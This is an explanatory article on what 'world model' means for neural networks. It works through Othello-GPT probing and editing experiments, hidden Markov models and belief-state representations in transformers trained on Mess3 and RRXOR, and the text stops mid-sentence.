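# World models in neural networks: whether the idea presupposes a hidden Markov model, and how to define it without sequences

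## What the question is and the terms it needs

In research on neural networks, a world model is something inside a network that represents whatever produced the network's data. The usual example comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip any enemy discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) gave a network only lists of moves ("E3, D3, C5") and trained it to continue them legally. They never gave it a board or the rules. They could then use the numbers the network computes along the way to tell which squares held black discs, which held white ones and which were empty.

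Li and colleagues describe world models as "understandable models of the process producing the sequences", which leaves open what kind of process that is. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives an influential answer by treating the data as the output of a hidden Markov model, roughly a machine that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible token at each step. The first question is whether calling the Othello board a world model already assumes hidden states that evolve in this way. The second is what "world model" could mean for data with no order, such as a photograph, or a Sudoku grid that enters the network all at once.

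The label "world model" matters because people use it to argue about whether language models learn anything beyond "surface statistics", meaning a list of correlations without an account of what causes them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Two researchers can agree on every measurement in the Othello experiment and still disagree about whether it found a world model.

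### Looking inside a network

Most of the networks in this debate are sequence models, which take a list of tokens and output a probability for each possible next token. In a language model a token is a word or part of one, and in the Othello case it is a square. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the example "The best pet is a", after which a decent model assigns a lot of probability to "dog" and "cat". Training runs many lists through the model, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the error, without any separate description of pets or the Othello board.

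The usual design for a sequence model is the transformer. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second layer, which reworks the information at each token's own position. Both layers add their results to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. For example, the vector for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, but if "water", "mud" and "fish" came earlier, attention layers can add information from those words, so that in later blocks the vector represents a riverbank and not a lender. After the last block, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for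 the next token.

Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular input, whereas its weights stay fixed after training. The Othello network has eight blocks, and after each block it has 512 activations for each move in the list. In this kind of transformer, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the 512 activations at the latest move can depend on the whole game so far. If the network represents the board anywhere, those activations are a sensible place to look.

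Researchers cannot read a board directly from 512 numbers, so they use a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic idea as training a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. For Othello, researchers run many games through the network, save the activations, and label each set with the true board, which an ordinary program can work out from the moves. They then fit a simple function from activations to labels on some of the games and test it on the rest. A linear probe for "E6 is occupied" multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a fitted weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts that E6 is occupied if the total is above zero. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. It can, for instance, predict that E6 is occupied only when some quantity falls in a middle range, which a linear probe cannot do because its weighted sum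 only rises or falls as that quantity grows.

That extra power can make a probe's success misleading. Suppose the activations hold only a compressed copy of the move list, and no board. Melanie Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that a powerful enough nonlinear probe, trained with boards as labels, could still learn to decode the moves and work out the board. The probe would then be computing the board rather than reading it from the network. A linear probe is too weak to do this, which is the main reason people prefer one. Another safeguard, which Li and colleagues used in 2022, is to fit the same probe to a network with random weights and see how much worse it does.

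Even a highly accurate linear probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. One part of the activations might encode the board while the output depends only on another part. An experimenter can test this by intervening on the activations. If E6 holds a white disc, for example, the experimenter can alter the activations until the probe classifies the disc as black, then run the rest of the computation. A black disc on E6 makes a different set of moves legal, so if the network's predictions shift to that set, they depend at least partly on the representation.

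Beckmann and Queloz retell an analogy of Kenneth Li's that illustrates both probes and interventions. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves, game after game, and eventually starts calling out legal moves of its own. Somebody inspects its perch, as a probe would, and finds two sorts of seeds laid out like the current board. Somebody then intervenes by rearranging the seeds, and when the crow returns, it calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position.

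### A machine with three hidden states

A sequence of states has the Markov property when the current state predicts the future as well as the entire past does. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with weather that is hot, cold or warm. If the weather is Markov, a forecaster who knows that today is hot gains nothing from learning that yesterday was cold. In symbols:

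P(next state | all states so far) = P(next state | current state)

They call this a very strong assumption, and for actual weather it surely is.

In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the states still have the Markov property, but they can't be observed directly. In the textbook's example, a climatologist in the year 2799 has no weather records for a long-past summer in Baltimore, only a diary in which a man noted how many ice creams he ate each day. The weather changes from day to day as a Markov chain, and the number of ice creams he eats each day depends on that day's weather. The climatologist has to infer the weather from the diary.

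Shai and colleagues use an even simpler machine, with three hidden states that we can call Zero, One and Random. From Zero, the machine always prints a 0 and moves to One. From One, it always prints a 1 and moves to Random. From Random, it tosses a fair coin, prints 0 or 1 accordingly, and goes back to Zero. An observer gets only the digits, perhaps 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1. (This machine prints while moving between states, whereas the textbook version emits from the state it is in. That is bookkeeping: with some extra states, either kind can imitate the other.)

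Although the hidden states are Markov, the digits are not, because the probabilities for the next digit depend on more than the last digit. After 1 1, the next digit must be 0, because two ones in a row occur only when the machine leaves One and the coin then comes up 1, which returns the machine to Zero. After 0 1, the machine must be in Random, so the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

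We need to distinguish four things. The world is whatever produces the data, here the machine with its rules. Its state is where the machine is at the moment. The observations are the digits. An observer's belief is a set of probabilities over the possible states, given the digits so far. Suppose someone knows the machine perfectly, starts watching at a random moment and sees a single 1. The odds are two to one that the digit came from One and not from the coin, so the belief is two thirds on Random and one third on Zero. A second 1 removes the doubt, although the machine was in a definite state throughout.

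Prediction therefore requires an estimate of the machine's current state as well as knowledge of how the machine works. Shai and colleagues separate two kinds of inference: learning the hidden structure, and using the tokens so far to work out which state the process is in. In a trained network, one would expect the weights to encode the structure and the activations, recomputed for each input, to encode the current state (or the belief about it).

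In Othello, the world is a game in progress, the state is the position of the discs together with whose turn it is, and the observations are the moves. A listener who knows the rules and has heard every move knows the state exactly, so their belief puts all its probability on that state and contains no further information. In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden, so a player's belief can be spread over many possible hands. We therefore cannot tell from a board recovered from an Othello network whether networks in general represent states or beliefs about states.

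### Two ways to presuppose a hidden Markov model

"This claim presupposes an HMM" can mean something very mild or something quite demanding, and a good deal hangs on which.

On the weak reading, it means only that some HMM describes the data, which assumes very little. Shai and colleagues remark in a footnote that assuming an HMM does not limit how sophisticated the training data can be, so long as the HMM can be arbitrarily large and start from any distribution over its states. *From Tokens to States* (2026) similarly fits every language model into the formalism of world models by treating the entire text so far as the state and appending one more token as the transition. The current state then contains the whole past by construction, so nothing earlier can add to it. Applied to Othello, this makes the state the list of moves rather than the board position, and a network could "have" this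 state just by storing its input.

On the strong reading, the world really has a compact set of hidden states and the network tracks them. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of transformers trained on poker, comes close to this reading. It counts something inside a network as a world model when that thing changes, token by token, in roughly the way the hidden state behind the data changes. A set of states is compact when many histories share a state. In Othello, different orders of moves can lead to the same position (a transposition), and the position and the side to move determine which moves can legally follow. If the state were the full move list, these histories would each have a separate state, so the set would not be compact.

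The strong reading would be false if the world had no compact set of states, or if it had one but the network predicted without using it. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has a compact set of states, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a program that predicts its boards perfectly by looking up the move sequence in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, which seems right.

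The pixels in a photograph depend on something hidden, namely the room in front of the camera. But a single photograph has no next state, so the Markov property has nothing to constrain. For a network that classifies photographs, "world model" therefore has to be defined without relying on steps in time.

### Rival meanings of "world model"

Researchers use the phrase for at least four different things.

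- **A readable state.** For Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, a network contains a world model when a simple function of its activations recovers a simplified state of the world.
- **A belief over states.** For Shai and colleagues, the thing to look for is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states.
- **Correct behaviour on all continuations.** For Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, a model has recovered the world when, after any valid history, it can generate exactly the continuations that the world allows.
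- **Simulating the effects of actions.** In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting, a world model predicts what each possible action would lead to.

These senses differ in how much hidden Markov structure they build in. The simulation sense has it by definition. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the typical formulation as three probability distributions: the next state given the current state and an action, the observation given the state, and the reward given the state and action. Without the actions and the reward, this formulation matches Jurafsky and Martin's HMM term for term. In *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), the AI company World Labs traces the original definition of "world model" to the same tradition, formally called the partially observable Markov decision process. But even here the formula alone is not enough, because *OpenWorldLib*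 argues that many tasks satisfy the equations without serving the purpose of a world model. This is much the same worry as the one about the weak reading.

Vafa and colleagues also assume states and transitions, but they treat the world as a finite automaton: in each state, a token either leads to exactly one next state or is forbidden. They test only the sequences a model accepts or generates, so their criterion does not depend on what the activations look like.

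The readable-state notion requires the least. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) describes it as "a representation or a mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism". A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure, as a street plan keeps connected streets connected. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave out the ability to simulate actions and require only the current state of the world. The Othello board meets that description, and the layout of a room shown in a single photograph might too, because a state can be readable even if no other state follows it.

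## Othello-GPT: a board recovered from a list of moves

Othello starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps at least one enemy disc between the new disc and another of the player's own in the same row, column or diagonal. All the trapped discs change colour. A player with no such move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move, after 60 moves at most.

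A disc never leaves the board, so the list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied. Working out the colours is harder, because a disc can change colour after it is placed. In a game that opens E3, D3, C5, the disc on D4 starts black, turns white on the second move and turns black again on the third, although neither player has placed a disc there. To work out its colour, you need to know which discs each move flipped, and that depends on the colours of other discs at the time.

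### Training on moves alone

Li and colleagues called their network Othello-GPT. It has about 25 million weights and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The tokens start as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input shows that C4 is next to B4.

They trained separate copies of the network on two kinds of games. The synthetic set had 20 million games of random legal moves. The championship set had about 140,000 games between expert human players, a fifth of which they kept back for testing. After training on synthetic games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen. After training on championship games the figure was 5.17%, and for an untrained network it was 93.29%.

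Memorised games can't explain this. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games from which they had left out every game that began with C5. Its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%. (Some of the boards in the missing games probably did come up in training through transpositions, but the network only ever received moves.)

Later measurements also show that the synthetic network mostly predicts legal moves, though it does noticeably worse near the end of the game. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found its top prediction legal in 99.94% of about 59,000 positions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, which stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58.

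### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues fitted a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with roughly 27% for the same probes on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares after the seventh of the eight blocks, compared with 26.2% for the random network. Their best error rate on the championship network was 9.4%.

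The comparison with a random network isn't conclusive, because training might only produce a record of the moves that is easier to decode. That explanation was still plausible in 2022 because the linear probes had failed.

The editing experiments were stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took a partial game, picked one square, and adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe's prediction of that square's state changed. Editing after a single block was not enough because attention in later blocks brings in unedited information from earlier moves, so they repeated the edit after every block from the fourth to the last.

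To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the altered board, say eight, and took the network's eight most probable moves. Each illegal move in that list counted as an error, as did each legal move missing from it. The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered boards, and its predictions after the edits averaged 0.12.

They also tried 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised what usually follows such boards, so it must have been working out legal moves, at least in part, from something that functions as a board. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) uses essentially the same test, flipping one disc after a 20-move opening, to compare Othello with variants that have different rules.

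### "Mine" and "yours"

The nonlinear result bothered some interpretability researchers, who expected networks to store facts as directions in the activations, readable with a weighted sum. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda started with individual neurons (single units inside a block) and noticed that some were active on every other move. One neuron in the sixth block seemed to respond to "D1 is white and E2 is black" on odd moves, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on even moves.

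This makes sense once we describe the discs from the point of view of the player about to move. One of the squares then always holds the mover's disc and the other holds the opponent's. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled every square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" and fitted linear probes again. Accuracy rose to 99.6%, from about 75% with the labels black, white and empty.

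A little algebra shows why the original labels defeated a linear probe. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let p be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The network stores something like

r = c × p

which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Recovering the colour means computing r × p, and no weighted sum of r and p equals their product. A small neural network can compute it, and Nanda speculates that the nonlinear probes had learned to do just that. In keeping with this, a linear probe for black and white works almost perfectly if one fits it only to positions where the same colour is to move.

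The relabelling also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the mover's by adding a fixed "mine" vector to the activations at each block, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding an "empty" vector erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, also reports near-perfect edits using directions from linear probes. The linear probe recovers more than a record of who placed which disc, since Garg found that a readout with that record but no flips gets 81% of squares right, against 99% for the probe.

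Legal moves in Othello depend only on which squares hold the current player's discs and which hold the opponent's. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. To determine the legal moves, the network's "state" therefore has to include whose turn it is if it labels the discs black and white, but not if it labels them "mine" and "yours".

The two descriptions also change differently over time. Most discs keep their colour from one move to the next, but in the relative description every disc that did not flip swaps its label when the turn passes to the other player. A researcher looking for a stable marker of "black on D4" would be looking for the wrong thing, even though the network does represent the square. Nanda and colleagues warn that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions".

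Black plays the odd moves and white the even moves only until somebody passes, and Othello-GPT's input doesn't mark passes. The rules determine when a player has to pass, so the list of moves is still enough to work out who made each one, but the network has to account for the passes itself. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal 98.67% of the time immediately after a pass, a bit below its usual rate.

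### Othello as a hidden Markov model

Synthetic Othello games are fairly easy to describe with a hidden Markov model. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a game by a starting board, a rule giving the legal moves on any board, and a rule giving the board that results from a move. The hidden state s is the board together with the player to move, and the visible tokens are the moves. The definition lacks only the probability of each move, which depends on how the games were generated.

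The sources differ on how the synthetic games were generated. Li and colleagues write that they produced them by "uniformly sampling leaves from the Othello game tree", which read literally means that every complete game was equally likely. Nanda instead describes choosing each move uniformly from the legal ones. Suppose a position has two legal moves, the first leaving one way to finish the game and the second leaving three. Choosing move by move gives each a probability of 1/2, while choosing uniformly among complete games gives the first 1/4 and the second 3/4.

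Choosing move by move is much the likelier account. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, report that the trained network spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves, as it should if the training games were generated that way. If K(s) is the number of legal moves in state s, the hidden Markov model is then:

P(move m and next state s′ | state s) = 1/K(s) if m is legal in s and leads to s′, and 0 otherwise

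Reading "leaves" literally would change the probabilities but not the choice of state. If G(s) is the number of ways to finish the game from s, the probability of a move leading to s′ would be G(s′)/G(s), and both numbers depend only on the board and the player to move. Under either procedure, once you know the board and the player to move, the earlier moves don't help you predict the rest of the game. Statisticians call such a summary of the past a sufficient statistic.

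Othello is an unusual hidden Markov model, though, because the board can always be worked out from the moves. The starting board is known, and each move takes a known state to exactly one next state. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accordingly treats the game as a deterministic process of updating boards. Someone who saw only the moves from move 20 onward would have to spread their belief over many boards. Othello-GPT always receives the game from the start, so only one board is ever possible and there is no need to distinguish the state from a belief about it.

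Li and colleagues didn't need any of these probabilities either. Their probes require the correct board for each list of moves, which follows from the rules of the game. Their edits require that the board and the player to move determine which moves are legal. Neither experiment would have to change if players chose their moves based on the whole history of the game. The process that produced the synthetic data has hidden Markov structure, but the claim that the network represents the board doesn't depend on it.

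Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot track a whole game by holding a board and updating it after each move. Each update would need the finished result of the previous one, so a transformer would need about 60 blocks, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to compute each board mostly in parallel, from the moves and any partial results computed at earlier positions.

There is still some evidence of updating, since a linear probe can also identify which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc, the network's predictions moved towards those expected for a board on which that disc had not flipped, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. They were unsure how this fits into the calculation of the whole board.

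### Why the board is not enough for human games

A human player's earlier moves are evidence about their habits and plans. Suppose half of all players are cautious and half are bold, and a certain position can arise through two move orders. Cautious players choose the first order 80% of the time, and bold players choose it 20% of the time. In that position, cautious players play C3 90% of the time, and bold players play it 30% of the time.

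An observer who saw the first order should think there is an 80% chance that the player is cautious, so the probability of C3 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. After the second order, that probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The board and the player to move are no longer a sufficient statistic, because they are the same in both cases but the best prediction differs.

Adding each player's style, and any plan that influences later moves, to the hidden state restores the Markov property. In the resulting hidden Markov model, the observer knows the board for certain but can only assign probabilities to the styles. The numbers above are only an illustration, and how much these additions would improve predictions of real championship games would have to be measured. If everyone played by one fixed rule that depended only on the board and whose turn it was, the earlier moves would again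 add nothing to the predictions.

The championship network seems to use more of the board than it needs to identify legal moves. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and recorded how much each edit changed the probability of the network's preferred move. In the synthetic network, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many others also mattered, which makes sense if it was predicting good moves. This is evidence that the network uses strategic features of the board, not that it remembers a player's habits.

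Cao and colleagues recount a finding by Vafa and colleagues that the championship network can predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another that leads to the same board. A predictor of human play should give the move somewhat different probabilities after the two openings, so this alone doesn't prove that the network has failed to represent the board. But 5.17% of its predictions are illegal and the probe's error is 9.4%, which suggests that its representation of the board is also less accurate.

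Cao and colleagues cite Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) among the studies in which linear probes recovered the board from a network trained on game records. Karvonen used real chess games and found that the network also estimated the players' skill, which helps to predict the next move but isn't fully determined by the arrangement of the pieces. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* extended the Othello tests to several other language models.

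### Many local rules

A sceptic can accept the probe results and still doubt that the network contains anything worth calling a "world model". The network may rely on many local rules, each covering a few squares, with no general model of the game. There is good evidence that it has such rules. Singh and colleagues tried to predict the activity of each of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth block with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "is E2 mine?" For 913 of them, a tree at most four questions deep accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity.

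Many of these rules detect one way a particular move can be legal. A neuron might respond when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds the mover's own, a diagonal pattern that makes C0 legal (columns are numbered from 0 here). To test whether the model uses such neurons, Singh and colleagues switched off the ones associated with a particular pattern. They then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where the same move was legal because of a different pattern.

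Switching off the neurons had a specific but partial effect. Outside the central 16 squares, it cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with the matching pattern, against 0.76% of the others. This tenfold difference is hard to explain unless the neurons do roughly what their trees describe. But in more than nine out of ten positions with the matching pattern, the probability did not fall that far, so Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms contribute to the prediction.

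The obvious reply to the sceptic is that these rules take the board as their input. "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" is a statement about discs and not about the order of moves. When Singh and colleagues built the trees from what probes read in the network's own activations, instead of from the true board, they worked about as well. They also removed from the activations the directions that the board probes use and fitted new linear probes. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three options, so the block seems to contain no second linear copy of the board. (A nonlinear copy could have survived.)

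Local rules that read from one shared board are quite different from a list of rules that go straight from past moves to the next move. If thousands of rules share a board, changing a disc on it should change the output of every rule that uses that disc, and this is what happened in the editing experiments. Othello's own legality rule is also a list of local patterns when written out square by square.

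The sceptic has a better case about how the network computes the board. Singh and colleagues quote a rule that earlier researchers found in the second block: if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". As stated, the rule is only a good guess, because it leaves out who owned B4 and C4 and whether D4 held a disc of the right colour to close the line. Other parts of the network have to correct it when it is wrong. The rule is therefore not the general procedure for flipping discs that a sceptic might require of a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires only a readable state, so a board put together from rough guesses still counts if it comes out right.

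The patchwork may matter more when the task changes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that networks that make legal Othello moves don't rely on the board when researchers fine-tune them on new tasks.

Even in ordinary games, the network doesn't rely only on its board. Nanda and colleagues compared the block after which the probes first got the entire board right with the block after which the network's top moves were first all legal. From about move 30, the top moves were sometimes all legal before the board was right, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when the probes only had to be right about the discs that make each legal move possible. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut such as "empty and surrounded by the opponent's discs" may often be enough. But edits to the board still worked in this half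 of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using its board alongside any shortcuts.

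## Belief states in transformers trained on hidden Markov models

The Othello experiments can't show what a network represents when the tokens don't determine the state. Shai and colleagues studied that case by training transformers on strings of tokens generated by small hidden Markov models they had chosen. They calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the state after every possible string, then looked for those beliefs in the transformers' activations.

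The world in these experiments is a hidden Markov model because the experimenters chose one to generate the training data. The claim that the transformer represents belief states also depends on the hidden Markov model more than the Othello claim does. The correct belief after a string of tokens depends on the hidden Markov model's probabilities, so without them researchers would have no target for a probe.

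### Updating a belief by hand

Shai and colleagues describe a hidden Markov model with one matrix per token. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a machine in state i prints x and moves to state j:

T(x)ᵢⱼ = P(print x and move to state j | now in state i)

Take the machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin toss, which they call the zero-one-random process. With the states in the order Zero, One, Random, the rows of its two matrices are:

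T(0): (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0), (½, 0, 0)

T(1): (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (½, 0, 0)

Write the observer's belief as a row of probabilities η. After the token x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

This is Bayes' rule. For each state, the multiplication adds up the probabilities of all the ways the machine could have printed x and reached that state. The denominator is the probability the observer gave x before seeing it, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

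Suppose the observer starts with η = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and sees a 1. Zero never prints a 1. One always prints a 1 and moves to Random. Random prints a 1 half the time and always moves to Zero. So ηT(1) = (⅙, 0, ⅓), which sums to ½, and the new belief is (⅓, 0, ⅔). If another 1 follows, only Random could have printed it. The product is (⅓, 0, 0), and dividing by its sum gives (1, 0, 0), so the observer knows the machine is in Zero. If the second digit is a 0 instead, the belief becomes (½, ½, 0) and the observer needs a third digit to be sure.

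Every belief that can arise from this start is in the table below, with the predictions that follow from it.

| Digits seen | Belief (Zero, One, Random) | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after that is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | ⅓, ⅔, 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 1 | ⅓, 0, ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 10 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| 11 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 or 100 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | ½ |
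| 01 or 101 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 1 |

Predicting the digits takes more structure than generating them. The machine has three states, but an observer predicting its output needs seven beliefs, four of which occur only while the observer is still working out which state the machine is in. Each new digit takes the observer from one belief to another with a known probability, so the beliefs are the states of a second hidden Markov model. In computational mechanics, the theory of optimal prediction that Shai and colleagues draw on, this second model is called the mixed-state presentation.

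Three of the seven beliefs give even odds for the next digit: the one before any digits, the one after 10, and certainty that the machine is in Random. They differ only in what they imply about later digits, so a predictor that merged them would predict the next digit equally well but could do worse on the one after. Because training scores the network at every position, keeping the three beliefs distinct can lower its total loss, even though each prediction concerns only one token.

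### The Mess3 experiment

The main experiment used Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three possible outputs, the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 90% and moves to each of the others with probability 5%. It then outputs the letter that belongs to its new state 85% of the time, and each of the other two 7.5% of the time.

Any state can print any letter, so the observer never becomes certain. If the observer starts with equal belief in all three states, a single A raises its belief in the first state to 85%. A second A raises that to about 97%. If the second letter is B instead, the beliefs in the three states become roughly 36%, 59% and 5%. Nearly every new string leads to a new belief, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

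Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle (in general, a simplex), where each corner represents certainty about one state. Updating on an A moves every point of the triangle into a smaller triangle near the A corner, and B and C do the same near theirs. After another letter, each small triangle contains three smaller ones, and so on. Plotting the beliefs for all strings therefore produces a fractal, a pattern that contains distorted copies of itself.

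Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer and a 64-number residual stream on strings from Mess3. It could see ten letters at a time, so they could run every possible input through it. They recorded the activations a in the last layer, just before the network turns them into a prediction, and used ordinary linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that made

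b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible, where b is the correct belief for that input. When they plotted Wa + c for all the inputs, the fractal appeared. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical miss of around 0.02.

They ran several checks on this result. The fractal was missing early in training and sharpened gradually, and the regression error fell along with the network's prediction error. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error was about the same. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as a target but broke its connection to the inputs. The regression then put every input near the centre of the triangle, as expected if there was no relationship to find, so fitting a linear map from 64 numbers to a fractal target isn't enough to produce the fractal.

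In the blog post that announced the work, Shai and colleagues wrote that language models learn "more than a world model", meaning that a network also has to represent how an observer's belief changes. But in a footnote they called the term "world model" contentious and said that not much in the post depended on it. That seems right, since the experiment would be the same without the term.

### Beliefs or next-token probabilities?

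In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked whether one could restate the main result without computational mechanics. His version was that an ideal predictor for this data would keep probabilities over the three hidden states and update them by Bayes' rule, and that a linear probe can recover those probabilities from the residual stream. This is a fair summary, and it helps explain the fractal, which will appear in any system that linearly represents the correct probabilities. Another commenter at first suspected that the fractal came mostly from the plotting method, but withdrew the objection after Shai confirmed that a linear projection of the activations produces it directly.

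A commenter called Nisan made a more serious objection, which is that in Mess3 the belief and the next-token probabilities carry the same information. The matrices show why. A machine in the first state prints an A next with probability 0.7725, and a machine in either of the others does so with probability 0.11375. If η₁ is the observer's probability for the first state, then

P(next letter is A) = 0.11375 + 0.65875 × η₁

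and the same holds for B and C with the other two states. The belief is just the next-token prediction on a different scale. A network trained to output next-token probabilities might well contain them, and a probe for beliefs would then succeed even if the network represented nothing about hidden states or the more distant future.

(The fit isn't completely automatic even so. A transformer's last step is linear in the logarithms of the probabilities, not in the probabilities themselves, so the network could have predicted perfectly without making the probabilities available to a linear probe.)

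In the paper that followed the post, Shai and colleagues answer the objection with a different machine, called random-random-XOR (RRXOR). It repeatedly prints two random bits and then their exclusive or (XOR), which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The machine has five hidden states, and an observer can have 36 different beliefs about them, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. For example, an observer who knows that the machine has just printed the first bit of a group should give even odds for the second, whether the first was 0 or 1. But if the second bit is 0, the third must match the first.

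After training a transformer on this process, they measured three distances for each pair of beliefs: between the beliefs as the probe read them from the network, between the correct beliefs according to the theory, and between the next-bit predictions. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's distances (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-bit predictions accounted for only 31%. The network was representing distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. Shai later wrote that, in hindsight, the most concrete change to make to the post would be to include this experiment.

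For RRXOR, the regression failed on each layer individually, including the last, and worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers into one long list. They had expected the last layer to lose some information, because by then only the odds for the next bit matter. But the joined list gives the regression at least four times as many numbers to work with, and a ten-bit window allows only about two thousand different inputs, which makes a good fit easier to get. The held-out and shuffled tests they describe were for Mess3. However, the RRXOR regression error also fell as the network's predictions improved, which the length of the list alone wouldn't explain.

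### Did it have to come out this way?

Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, questioned whether the result should have been surprising, since it seemed to follow directly from the good regulator theorem. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published this theorem in 1970, and people usually summarise it as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. If a good predictor must also model what it predicts, we should expect to find that model inside it.

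Part of this is correct. Shai and colleagues cite a stricter theorem from computational mechanics that applies to recurrent networks. A recurrent network carries a fixed-size set of numbers forward from one token to the next and can't look back at earlier tokens. It can therefore predict as well as possible only if those numbers contain all the information from the past that bears on the future.

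A transformer can look back at every earlier token in its window, so it could in principle work out what it needs at each position from scratch. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". Neither theorem implies that a weighted sum should be enough to read the belief. Shai and colleagues point to a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, which solves RRXOR perfectly but doesn't represent the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee the linear representation they found. They needed an experiment to establish it because it depends on which solutions training tends to reach.

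If a perfect predictor can lack a linear representation of beliefs, a failed linear probe doesn't prove that another network has no model of the process. Similarly, the failure of the black-and-white probes didn't prove that Othello-GPT had no representation of the board.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayesian updating works one token at a time, because each new belief depends on the previous one, whereas attention takes in all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked how a transformer uses attention to arrive at Bayesian beliefs. They trained single-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream after attention but before the rest of the layer. The activations there also formed a fractal, but it differed from the one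 formed by the Bayesian beliefs.

It matched what an observer would get by treating each token separately and adding up the results. Let π be the belief before any tokens. The halfway point is then

π + the sum, over all tokens so far, of [P(current state | that token alone) − π]

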